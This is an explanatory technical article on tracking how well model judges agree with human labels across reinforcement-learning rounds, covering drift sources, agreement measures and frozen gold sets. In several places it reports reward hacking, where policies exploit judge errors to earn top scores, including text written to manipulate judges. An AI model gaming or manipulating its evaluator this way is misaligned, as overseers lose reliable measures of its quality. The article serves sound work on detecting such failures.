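# Tracking agreement between model judges and humans across training rounds

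## What changes between rounds when a model judge labels the data

Language models get much of their later training from feedback on their own outputs. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a scoring model on those comparisons to rate further answers. Developers also prompt ordinary language models to rate answers against written criteria. Both kinds of scorer are *judges*, models that score or rank outputs in place of a human labeler. The model being trained is the *policy*. Developers use judges because there is no answer key for a helpful reply or a good summary, and because there are many outputs to score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight outputs for each of about 117,000 prompts, so a single pass through the prompts produces more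 than 900,000 outputs to score.

All of this depends on *agreement*, meaning how often, or how closely, the judge's labels match human labels on the same items. Developers usually measure agreement before training starts. Training then changes the policy's outputs, so the measurement may describe a kind of output that the policy no longer produces.

### One round, step by step

A *round* is one cycle of sampling outputs, judging them and updating the policy. The set-up in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is typical. The training program takes a batch of prompts and has the policy, a small model of 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters, write eight responses to each. The judge checks every response against criteria specific to the prompt, and the program turns its verdicts into one reward per response. The update method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares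 each reward r with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The program adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The updated policy then receives the next prompts and writes somewhat different responses. Continuous reinforcement learning repeats this cycle hundreds of times without a natural break, so in that setting a round means the period between two audits.

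Suppose the judge gives the eight responses 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the response with the 9 has an advantage of about 2.1, the largest in the group. If a careful human would have given that response a 5, training still pushes the policy toward it just as strongly. A judge that adds two points to every response does no harm at this step, because subtracting the mean removes the constant. The damaging errors favor one kind of response over another, such as long replies over short ones.

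Some judges score single outputs and others rank pairs, and Liu and colleagues built both kinds. Their single-output judge gives each response a score from 0 to 9. Their pairwise judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a response's reward is the share of the other responses that it beats. Eight responses make 28 pairs with one win in each, so the average win rate is one half in every round, however good the policy is. Liu and colleagues therefore had to compare their policy with a fixed model, GPT-4o, to follow its progress. Pairwise judging also made training take roughly six times as long.

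In theory, comparing pairs of responses has an advantage over scoring each response alone. A single response's score depends on the other responses in the judge's training data, much as a chess rating depends on the pool of opponents. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with unlimited data, the best single-output reward model depends on the policy that generated its training pairs, while a model that takes both responses as input essentially does not. But real judges learn from finite data and can misjudge pairs unlike those they were trained on. In the experiments at Meta and Yale, a pairwise judge that answered without reasoning first picked the same winner as the reference labels on 90.0% of test pairs, but the policy trained on it still ended in severe *reward hacking*, earning high scores by exploiting the judge's errors.

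Developers must also decide whether to freeze the judge or update it. A frozen judge keeps scores from early and late rounds on one scale. It also gives the policy a stationary objective, which is the case *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes for a fixed reward model. An updated judge has a better chance of keeping up with new outputs. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round has two policy updates and one reward model update. Kimi's post on K2 describes a model that acts as its own critic and continuously updates that critic using the latest policy's outputs on tasks with checkable answers. *CineEvolve* (2026), which works on video, refreshes the critic's training pool with new storyboards after each phase of policy training because the policy's failures have changed. Another model labels those storyboards,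 so this kind of update brings the judge closer to that model and not necessarily to people. Once the judge changes, a higher score in round 12 than in round 11 may reflect a better policy or a more lenient judge.

### Three things that can move

For labels that either match or do not, agreement in round t is a probability:

Aₜ = P[Jₜ(x) = Hₜ(x)], with x drawn from Dₜ

Here Dₜ is the distribution of outputs that the policy produces in round t, Jₜ(x) is the judge's label for output x, and Hₜ(x) is the label that the human raters would give it. (With a pairwise judge, x is a pair of outputs.) All three have the subscript t because each can change between rounds.

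*Policy shift* is a change in D, the kind of outputs the judge labels. For example, a policy that answers customer complaints might write short, uneven replies in early rounds. Ten rounds later, nearly all its replies open with two sentences of sympathy. The judge could tell useful short replies from useless ones, but it now treats sympathetic replies as if they solved the customer's problem. The judge's weights and prompt haven't changed, and neither has the labelers' standard.

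*Judge change* means that J gets new weights, a new model version, a new prompt or a new rubric. Usually, a vendor replaces the model behind its programming interface or a colleague tightens one sentence of the scoring prompt. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a preprint about monitoring live products, tested both kinds of change. Switching the judge from one Gemini version to another shifted scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale in two datasets. Someone reading a training log could easily mistake a shift of that size for a round of progress. In loops designed to update their judge, judge change happens on a schedule.

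*Rater drift* is a change in H, the standard that human labelers apply. After reading several hundred fluent answers, a labeler may start to reject a plain one that she would have passed in her first week, or the team may bring in new contractors and give them revised guidelines. Measured agreement then falls even though the judge and the outputs are the same as before. This drift is hard to detect because the judge is measured against the human labels. Human labelers also disagree with one another at any given time, and Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, advise comparing a judge's agreement with the agreement between human annotators wherever that figure exists. The agreement between two independent humans on the same items is called the *human ceiling*.

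"Judge drift" has two opposite meanings in the literature. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement because the cases have changed, while Li uses it for a judge that has itself changed. The two problems need different remedies. Restoring an earlier version of the judge may undo a change in the judge, but it does nothing when a policy shift has changed the cases.

### Why the judge's own score does not show the fall

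The judge's score S is the sum of true quality Q and the judge's error E. Training favors responses with high S. If Q and E vary independently among the sampled responses, with equal variance and bell-shaped distributions, then on average half of the amount by which a high-scoring response exceeds the mean score is error. If the responses are close in quality but the judge's errors vary widely, almost all of that amount is error. The error grows over many rounds because the judge overrates some features that the policy can reproduce on any prompt, such as a confident closing line. The mean of S rises whether the policy has increased Q or E, so S alone is not enough to tell which has increased.

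Researchers knew of the effect before language models served as judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which a new agent trained from scratch against a frozen, fully trained reward model for an Atari game. The reward model's score for the agent rose over training while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. The gap was easy to see because Atari games have a built-in score, which summaries and chat replies lack.

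Liu and colleagues used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of the human standard. They trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its labels and tested them on 738 fixed examples. The largest judge that scores directly, without reasoning first, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.88 (the measure corrects agreement for chance; 1 is perfect), which is very good by the usual standards of judge validation. They then used the judges to train policies. Given enough steps, most of the policies reached 9, the highest score their judge could give. But when gpt-oss-120b scored the policies, all of them showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. A larger judge only delayed the hacking and raised the peak score beforehand. Strictly, the experiment shows lost agreement with gpt-oss-120b, not with people, but the mechanism does not depend on who sets the standard.

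Those top scores came on held-out test prompts. A held-out evaluation guards against a policy that has memorized its training prompts. But when the training judge also grades the test, the evaluation isn't the independent check teams often assume it is, because the judge makes the same errors on new prompts. Using a different model as the grader helps less than one might hope. Some policies in the same study also scored highly with model judges not used in their training, and when the researchers read the outputs, they found text written to manipulate a judge.

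### Why earlier agreement carries no guarantee

Selection explains why the score keeps rising. A judge that was accurate at the start can become less accurate because its agreement with humans is an average over a particular distribution of outputs, and training changes that distribution. Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 95% of short answers and 60% of long ones. If 90% of answers are short, its overall agreement is 91.5%. If training makes 70% of answers long, agreement falls to 70.5%, even though the judge is as accurate on each kind of answer as before.

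For judges that developers fit to human comparisons, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a sharper account. They treat the problem as *covariate shift*, a standard term in statistics for a change in the inputs while the relation between an input and its correct label stays put. In the notation above, D moves and H does not. Let θ₁ be the judge parameters that best match human preferences on the first policy's outputs, and θₜ those that do so on the outputs of round t. Let Lₜ be the judge's expected loss, a measure of its error, on the round-t outputs. Then by definition

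Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

and equality typically holds only at the first training step. More labels on the first policy's outputs do not close the gap. They bring the fitted judge closer to θ₁, which is the wrong target for round t. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, and the estimated direction of the policy update generally inherits the fault. So the loop may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

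The researchers state that the argument requires the judge to be *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the human standard exactly. For example, the best straight line for the left-hand stretch of a curve is wrong on the right, and adding a million more points on the left will not fix it. A model flexible enough to trace the whole curve could in principle avoid this problem. Current judges probably meet the condition, since it is hard to believe that any of them represents human preferences exactly.

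Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-dimensional toy problem, where the judge is a network with one hidden layer of four units. The judge ranks pairs of samples accurately near the initial policy. As the policy moves away, its accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward improves at first and then worsens.

How much accuracy can a judge lose? Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, prove an upper limit:

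error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. K limits how steeply the judge's score can change as its input changes. The formula was meant for transfer between domains, such as from English to Korean, but it also applies to the first and current rounds. The bound is reassuring while the outputs have moved only a little. Because a large W permits almost any error and K is rarely known for a large model, the formula is better for reasoning about error than for setting an alarm.

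Measurements mostly agree with the theory. In *D2PO* (2024), the accuracy of a static reward model on the policy's current outputs generally decreased during training, while a reward model that kept receiving new labels stayed more accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models that are accurate on other models' outputs but inaccurate on the policy's own tend to cause reward hacking. Kleinkop and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy also depended on the data in simulated chatbot monitoring, where no policy was being trained. They tuned the judge's prompt on incoming feedback, then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. In one configuration, the tuned prompt's median error was 58% lower than the untuned prompt's before the change and 12% higher immediately afterward, with no prompt update in between. Specialization to the earlier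 data would explain the reversal, but they do not claim to have established that cause.

A judge can still remain reliable as the policy changes, even without a guarantee. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's stated probabilities stayed close to the true rate of correct answers while the policy changed, over 25,600 samples per run, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This could be checked because every sample had an answer key. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) points out that most studies test static judges on fixed datasets, so a published agreement figure seldom shows whether a judge will remain reliable in a particular training loop.

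Without an answer key, the evidence has to come from human labels, which a team can use in two ways. A *frozen gold set* is a held-out set of items whose human labels the team fixes before training. Because the items and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the judge's agreement with them points to a change in the judge. Li relies on this in product monitoring. In a *fresh audit*, humans label a sample of the current round's outputs, and the team compares those labels with the judge's. Similarly, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) has teams test for each new policy whether a judge calibrated on a small set of trusted labels is still valid.

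## Choosing a measure of agreement

Whether the human labels come from a frozen gold set or a fresh audit, the result is a list of outputs with two labels each, one from the judge and one from a person. A team has to reduce that list to a few numbers it can compare between rounds. This is harder in a training loop than in a one-off evaluation because successful training raises the share of good outputs, and several common measures change with that share even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

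### The measures and their formulas

With pass/fail labels, every output falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for counts, and n is their total.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | a | b |
| Human rejects | c | d |

*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs on which the labels match:

pₒ = (a + d) / n

It is easy to explain, but it includes agreement by luck. If the humans and the judge each accepted 90% of outputs at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

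pₑ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement that two unrelated labelers would reach by chance if they had the same acceptance rates as the humans and the judge. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, with the human label deciding what is bad:

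false acceptance rate = c / (c + d)

Its counterpart, the false rejection rate, is b / (a + b). Some teams report the share of accepted outputs that are bad, c / (a + c), instead of the false acceptance rate, but that share can fall while the false acceptance rate rises.

Graded scores need two more measures. *Correlation* shows whether the judge gives high scores to the outputs that humans score highly, and the *mean signed gap* shows whether the judge is more generous than humans overall:

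r = Σ(Jᵢ − J̄)(Hᵢ − H̄) / √[Σ(Jᵢ − J̄)² × Σ(Hᵢ − H̄)²]

gap = (1/n) Σ(Jᵢ − Hᵢ)

Jᵢ and Hᵢ are the judge's and the human's scores for output i, and a bar marks an average. Here r is the Pearson correlation, and the Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. A judge that scores every output two points higher than the human does has a correlation of 1 and a gap of +2, so neither number can replace the other.

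The gap between the judge's mean score and the human mean is especially useful in a training loop. If human scores stand for true quality, the gap estimates the judge's average error, and its growth estimates how much of a rise in the judge's score is error. Suppose the judge's mean rises from 6.0 to 7.5 over five rounds while the human mean rises from 6.0 to 6.4. The gap grows from 0 to 1.1, so 1.1 points of the judge's 1.5-point rise are error. This calculation requires the judge and the humans to use the same scale in the same way.

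The signed gap can be zero even when individual errors are large, because positive and negative errors cancel out. For scores from 1 to 5, Kleinkop and colleagues used the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|Jᵢ − Hᵢ|, which ignores direction. With the best tuned prompts in their first comparison, the judge's scores differed from the average human rating by about half a point on average. Teams can report the mean absolute error next to the signed gap without collecting more labels.

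### Matching the measure to the labels

When judges compare pairs of responses, raw agreement is a good headline number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that head-to-head comparisons produce balanced labels, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the majority answer. This holds if the team shuffles the order of the responses so that the better one comes first about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is raw agreement, so 90% agreement means a kappa of 0.80.

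A pairwise judge chooses between two responses instead of accepting or rejecting one, so it has no false acceptance rate, but its errors can still favor one kind of response. Among the pairs where the judge disagrees with the humans, a team can count how often it picked the longer response, or the more flattering one. The team should also show the judge each pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) defines *position flip rate* as the share of items on which the verdict changes after a swap. Repeatability is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the first response would give the same verdicts every time it was rerun on the pairs in the same order.

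Pass/fail labels are more difficult because one label usually dominates, and researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when that happens. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which studies chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa because it is supposed to be robust to imbalance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it can fall sharply on skewed labels even when raw agreement is high.

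A judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, even though its raw agreement with humans can be high. But kappa can also be low when agreement is nearly perfect. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 edited texts for whether the edit had changed the intended feature. One rater answered yes for all 100 and the other for 98. They agreed on 98% of the texts, and kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 98%. Kappa is therefore reasonable for comparing two judges on the same items, but it is a poor measure to plot over rounds in which the acceptance rate is climbing.

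The usual substitutes for kappa also have problems. With two labels, prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) equals 2pₒ − 1, which is rescaled raw agreement. Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's form but sets chance agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two acceptance rates. This prevents kappa's collapse when the labels are unbalanced, but AC1 can rise while the judge gets worse at catching bad outputs. Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and the share of bad outputs that it rejects. This average doesn't depend on how many outputs are good, because neither share does.

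In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 outputs violated a safety rule. Judge A missed 20 of the violations and judge B missed 36, but B raised fewer false alarms on the harmless outputs. B therefore had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), even though A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that ranked five models most correctly. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

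For graded scores, exact matching is too strict because it treats a miss by one level like a miss by four. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* charges each miss by its squared distance:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of outputs that humans score i and the judge scores j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weighting does not help when nearly all scores are close together. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated legal analysis, two annotators gave almost every item a 4 or a 5. On one dimension they matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. The same problem can arise in late rounds of training, when most outputs earn top marks, so the signed gap and the mean absolute error are safer measures there.

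GRPO depends on how well the judge orders responses to the same prompt. A correlation over all prompts together can be high merely because the judge and the humans both give low scores on hard prompts. It is better to compute the correlation within each prompt and average the results.

### Why every figure needs the human ceiling

A model judge's kappa with humans should be compared with the kappa humans reach with each other. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports an average kappa of 0.41 between a model and human raters on 59 verdicts about moral dilemmas. The two humans reached only 0.59 with each other, so the model fell 0.18 short of human agreement, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.41 and 1. However much the judge is improved, it shouldn't be expected to reach 0.9 reliably against a single human's labels.

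The ceiling has to use the same measure on the same items. For false acceptance, the team measures how often a second person accepts an output that the first rejected. If that happens 25% of the time, a judge at 30% is close to human performance and a judge at 67% is far from it. For the signed gap, the team compares the judge's gap with the difference between two people's average scores, which shows how much generosity varies from person to person. A ceiling measured in round 1 does not carry over to round 5, because the later outputs may be harder to tell apart. If raw agreement is 80% in both rounds, the judge could be steady, or it could have gotten worse while the outputs became easier for people to label.

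Teams often compare the judge with a consensus of several people. This makes agreement look slightly higher than a comparison with one person would, because a consensus averages out individual quirks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports both comparisons for judges of scientific work. On one dimension, the judge's kappa with the consensus of five experts was 0.77, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The judges' agreement with individual experts, which is the fairer comparison with agreement between two humans, ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the dimensions.

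### Two rounds with the same agreement

Suppose a team labels 400 outputs in round 1 and another 400 in round 5. Humans accept half of the outputs in round 1 and 85% in round 5. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the judge has its round 1 error rates on round 5's outputs.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 5 with round 1's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 170 | 320 | 289 |
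| Human accepts, judge rejects | 30 | 20 | 51 |
| Human rejects, judge accepts | 30 | 40 | 9 |
| Both reject | 170 | 20 | 51 |

The same counts give these measures:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 5 with round 1's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 64% | 85% |
| Mean signed gap (points of acceptance) | 0 | +5 | −10.5 |
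| False acceptance rate | 15% | 67% | 15% |
| False rejection rate | 15% | 6% | 15% |

Raw agreement stays at 0.85, while kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32. A large part of that fall is harmless. In round 5, the judge accepts 90% of outputs and the humans 85%, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / 0.22 = 0.32. A judge with unchanged error rates would have accepted 74.5%, and its kappa would have been 0.54. The new base rate alone therefore accounts for the drop from 0.70 to 0.54, and the change in the judge accounts for the rest. These two effects cannot be separated from the two kappas alone. AC1 rises, as if agreement had improved.

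The judge became worse at rejecting bad outputs. It wrongly accepted 30 of 200 in round 1 and 40 of 60 in round 5. A bad output in round 5 therefore has a two in three chance of being rewarded, so training puts little pressure on the faults that remain. Meanwhile, the share of accepted outputs that are bad fell from 15% (30 of 200 accepted) to 11% (40 of 360 accepted), because there were fewer bad outputs to accept. A team that tracked this share would wrongly conclude that the judge had become more trustworthy.

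Balanced accuracy does reflect the change, but it would fall just as far if the judge had become too harsh. Collot and colleagues themselves advise looking at the underlying table. For pass/fail labels, a team should report the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, along with the counts. The counts matter because the 67% here is based on only 60 rejected outputs.

The two error rates also explain the judge's own acceptance rate. Let x be the true share of good outputs, TPR the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and FPR its false acceptance rate. The judge then accepts a share

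y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

and a true improvement of Δx appears as (TPR − FPR) × Δx. Statisticians call the factor *Youden's J*. It was 0.70 in round 1, so the true gain of 35 points should have appeared as 24.5 points and taken the judge's acceptance rate from 50% to 74.5%. The actual rate was 90%, and the extra 15.5 points came from changes in the judge's errors. Collot and colleagues use this formula to compare models, on the assumption that the error rates are the same for each model. Between training rounds, that assumption is exactly what the human labels have to check.

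### Does better agreement give a better policy?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works to choose the judge with the highest agreement on a fixed test. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They first tested 113 reward models on *best-of-N* sampling, where a fixed policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks.

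The results differed for reinforcement learning, where the policy shifts during training. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that suited the training setup produced policies of similar quality across scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped significantly, even for some of the benchmark's top scorers, when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from a different mix of prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Their test was lenient because it counted only the best checkpoint of each run, ignoring any damage later in training.

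Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges used to train creative-writing models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, called Gold, on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. Gold relabeled story pairs, and they trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges had higher accuracy against Gold's labels at every size. Each judge then trained a policy. At every step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders to pick the better one, and the update made stories like the winner more probable. Gold rated the resulting policies with Elo scores.

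Verdict-only judges were less accurate than reasoning judges but usually trained the better policy. Their policies reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 Elo points, or about two wins in three comparisons on the usual scale. The uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

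A comparison within one kind of judge avoids that problem. Raychev and colleagues saved checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step version trained better policies than the more accurate 300-step version. This is one ablation on one judge, and it isn't evidence against accuracy in general, since larger judges and trained judges mostly reached higher peaks than small or untrained ones.

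A more serious limit is that no person rated the stories. Gold is itself a verdict-only model, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs. When another model compared the two kinds of policy, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's peak checkpoint opened with the same line. The study therefore shows that the judge with the highest static accuracy against a reference is not necessarily the one that trains the best policy by that reference. It does not show whether human readers would agree with the ranking.

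Two judges can also have nearly the same accuracy but opposite effects on the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily under both, but one policy improved and the other collapsed. The judge behind the collapse more often reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, such as preferring a reply for its bullet points when its real merit was empathy. On one benchmark, this was true of 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for the other judge. Across a small set of judges, accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required a sound reason correlated at 0.92 or more. Several of those judges came from the team's own method, and a model graded the reasons, so the second correlation is probably too high.

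*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why counting errors predicts so little. Training favors a response only if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose a reward model gives a good response 2 points and a bad one 3. If the policy's average score is 5, training discourages both, and the wrong order does little harm. If the average is 1, training favors the bad response over the good one. An error also matters little if the policy almost never writes the response. Some errors help, because a policy that often writes mediocre responses can get stuck on them if they earn a decent reward. Scoring them too low can move the policy toward excellent ones sooner.

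They turned this into a measure. Ordinary *ranking accuracy* counts an example as correct when the preferred response y⁺ outscores every rejected response y⁻:

max r(y⁻) < r(y⁺)

*Harm-aware accuracy* also excuses a wrong order when all the rejected responses score below V, the average score of the policy's own responses to that prompt:

max r(y⁻) < max{r(y⁺), V}

To test it, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination. They measured the gain with a separate reward model treated as ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain than ranking accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models per policy, a correlation of that size is hard to distinguish from zero. The measure depends on V, which they computed for the initial policy. V changes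 as the policy trains, so a team that uses the measure in a loop would have to recompute V every round.

The theory supports reporting scores that are too high separately from scores that are too low. High scores for bad responses are the errors most likely to lead to reward hacking, and the false acceptance rate measures them when labels are pass/fail. Agreement is better for ruling out poor candidate judges than for ranking good ones. A team can then train the policy with each remaining candidate in a short trial run and have people rate the results. Malik and colleagues add that the team should use the top model's training recipe rather than the finished model, so that the judge and the policy share a base model.

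## Re-scoring a fixed set of human-labeled examples

A frozen gold set needs human labels only once, and re-scoring it with the judge every round is cheap. In Li's study, a call to the stronger of two judges cost $0.00156, so re-scoring 200 items would cost about 31 cents. But a gold set can reveal only a change in the judge, not the other changes that can lower agreement in a training loop.

### Building and freezing the set

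A random sample of the starting policy's outputs is the simplest choice, but it contains too few bad ones if the policy is already decent. When 90% of outputs are good, a sample of 300 has about 30 bad outputs, and the false acceptance rate depends on those 30 alone. It is better to *stratify*, which means dividing a larger pool into groups and drawing a set number of items from each. The groups can differ in task, length and rough quality, and the pool can include outputs from weaker and stronger models. One group should hold outputs whose style is a poor guide to their quality, such as a polished reply with a false claim in it, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the judge overrates.

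Once the set is stratified, overall agreement on it no longer estimates agreement on the policy's own outputs, so the team should report results for each group. An average can also hide a problem confined to one group. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell mildly in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics missed the fall in every run, while one that tested each topic separately caught it in nearly three quarters of runs on the same budget.

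At least two people should label each item independently, and the team should keep their individual labels as well as the consensus, because the individual labels give the human ceiling on these items. The team should also keep the items on which labelers disagree, since dropping them makes the set easier than the judge's real work. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a 500-item test of judging steps in mathematical solutions. They kept a pair of steps only if a reward model and OpenAI's o1 preferred the same step, and only if o1 gave the same verdict in both orders. Their judges score above 90% on the remaining pairs, but that is weak evidence of how they handle less clear-cut ones.

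Freezing the set means not changing the items, the labels or the labeling guidelines once scoring has begun. If a label turns out to be plainly wrong, the team can correct it but then has to recompute every earlier result with the corrected label. That requires saving the judge's score for each item in each round, along with the judge's version, prompt and sampling settings.

Neither the policy nor the judge may train on the set. Teams are more likely to break this rule by accident when they tune the judge's prompt. If someone reads ten examples from the set that the judge got wrong and adds a sentence to the rubric that fixes eight of them, agreement on the set goes up, probably by more than agreement on other outputs does. Prompt tuning therefore needs separate labeled examples.

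The judge should score the whole set before training, after every round, and both before and after any planned change to the judge. If the judge samples its answers, the same output can get a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next, so the team should score the set several times at the start to measure this noise.

### Why only the judge can move the result

On a frozen gold set, the team does not measure Aₜ, the agreement on round t's outputs. It measures

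Gₜ = P[Jₜ(x) = H₀(x)], with x drawn from D₀

D₀ is the distribution of the frozen items, and H₀ is the set of labels they received before training. Only the judge, Jₜ, can vary between rounds, so Gₜ doesn't reflect policy shift, which changes D, or rater drift, which changes H. If the team also freezes the judge, Jₜ equals J₀, and Gₜ equals G₀ in every round, apart from noise in the judge's answers. Agreement on the gold set would then stay steady even if the policy had learned to fool the judge on every prompt.

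Suppose the judge of the customer-complaint policy agrees with humans on 90% of 300 frozen replies before training. Ten rounds later, agreement on current replies may have fallen to 65% because the judge counts their opening sympathy as help. Agreement on the frozen replies is still 90% because they contain little of this sympathy.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark can hold steady while the policy it trains stops improving. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together without human data: one that writes tasks, a policy that answers them, and a judge. When they froze the judge, the policy kept pace with the one in the full version for three iterations, then stopped improving. It finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks, which other models graded. Because the judge was frozen, its accuracy on a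 public benchmark stayed at 92.61% throughout. Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the judge, which they think could no longer separate good responses from bad ones once the policy had caught up with it.

Steady agreement on the fixed set confirms that the judge has not changed, which a team cannot take for granted when a vendor hosts the judge. The preregistered audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had older and newer versions of hosted judges grade the same human-graded essays. As expected, the updates changed how harshly the judges graded in all five comparisons. The auditors had also expected agreement with human graders to stay the same, but quadratic-weighted kappa rose in two comparisons, fell in two, and gave an unclear result in one. One update of Claude Sonnet raised kappa by 0.025 to 0.059, and the next lowered it by 0.090 to 0.128. A team therefore cannot assume that a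 newer judge is better. The auditors could not tell whether new weights or changes in how the vendor runs the model caused these shifts, because the vendor can change both without changing the model's name.

Along with the average score on the set, a team should plot the spread of scores and the share of items whose score changed. The average alone would not reveal that a judge had started giving most items the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared neighboring versions of judges on a frozen collection of proposals. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave an identical score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. With so many ties, the ranking was close to arbitrary. In GRPO training, such a judge would often give all eight responses to a prompt the same score. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing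 from that prompt.

### Li's method for catching a judge change

Li's method, from a single-author preprint of June 2026, uses a fixed set to distinguish a decline in product quality from a change in the judge. Li designed the method for live products, not for training. A cheap judge scores every product output, and a strong judge scores a sample. The main monitor raises an alarm when the strong judge's scores fall. A stricter judge would also lower the scores, so the alarm does not show whether the product or the judge has changed.

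The fixed set consists of *anchors*, items that people rated before monitoring began and that the team leaves out of the main monitor's calibration. At regular positions in the stream, say every fifth, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random. Let y be its score and h the human rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Li rescales the gap between them:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The value g is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree, higher when the judge is more generous, and lower when it is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores every anchor, and the average g becomes the baseline, g₀. A judge that was always a little generous therefore triggers an alarm only if its scoring departs from this baseline.

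Because the human ratings h never change, the average gap over the whole set shifts by half as much as the judge's average score. A team could therefore detect such a shift on unlabeled items. It needs the labels to find out whether the new judge is closer to people or further away.

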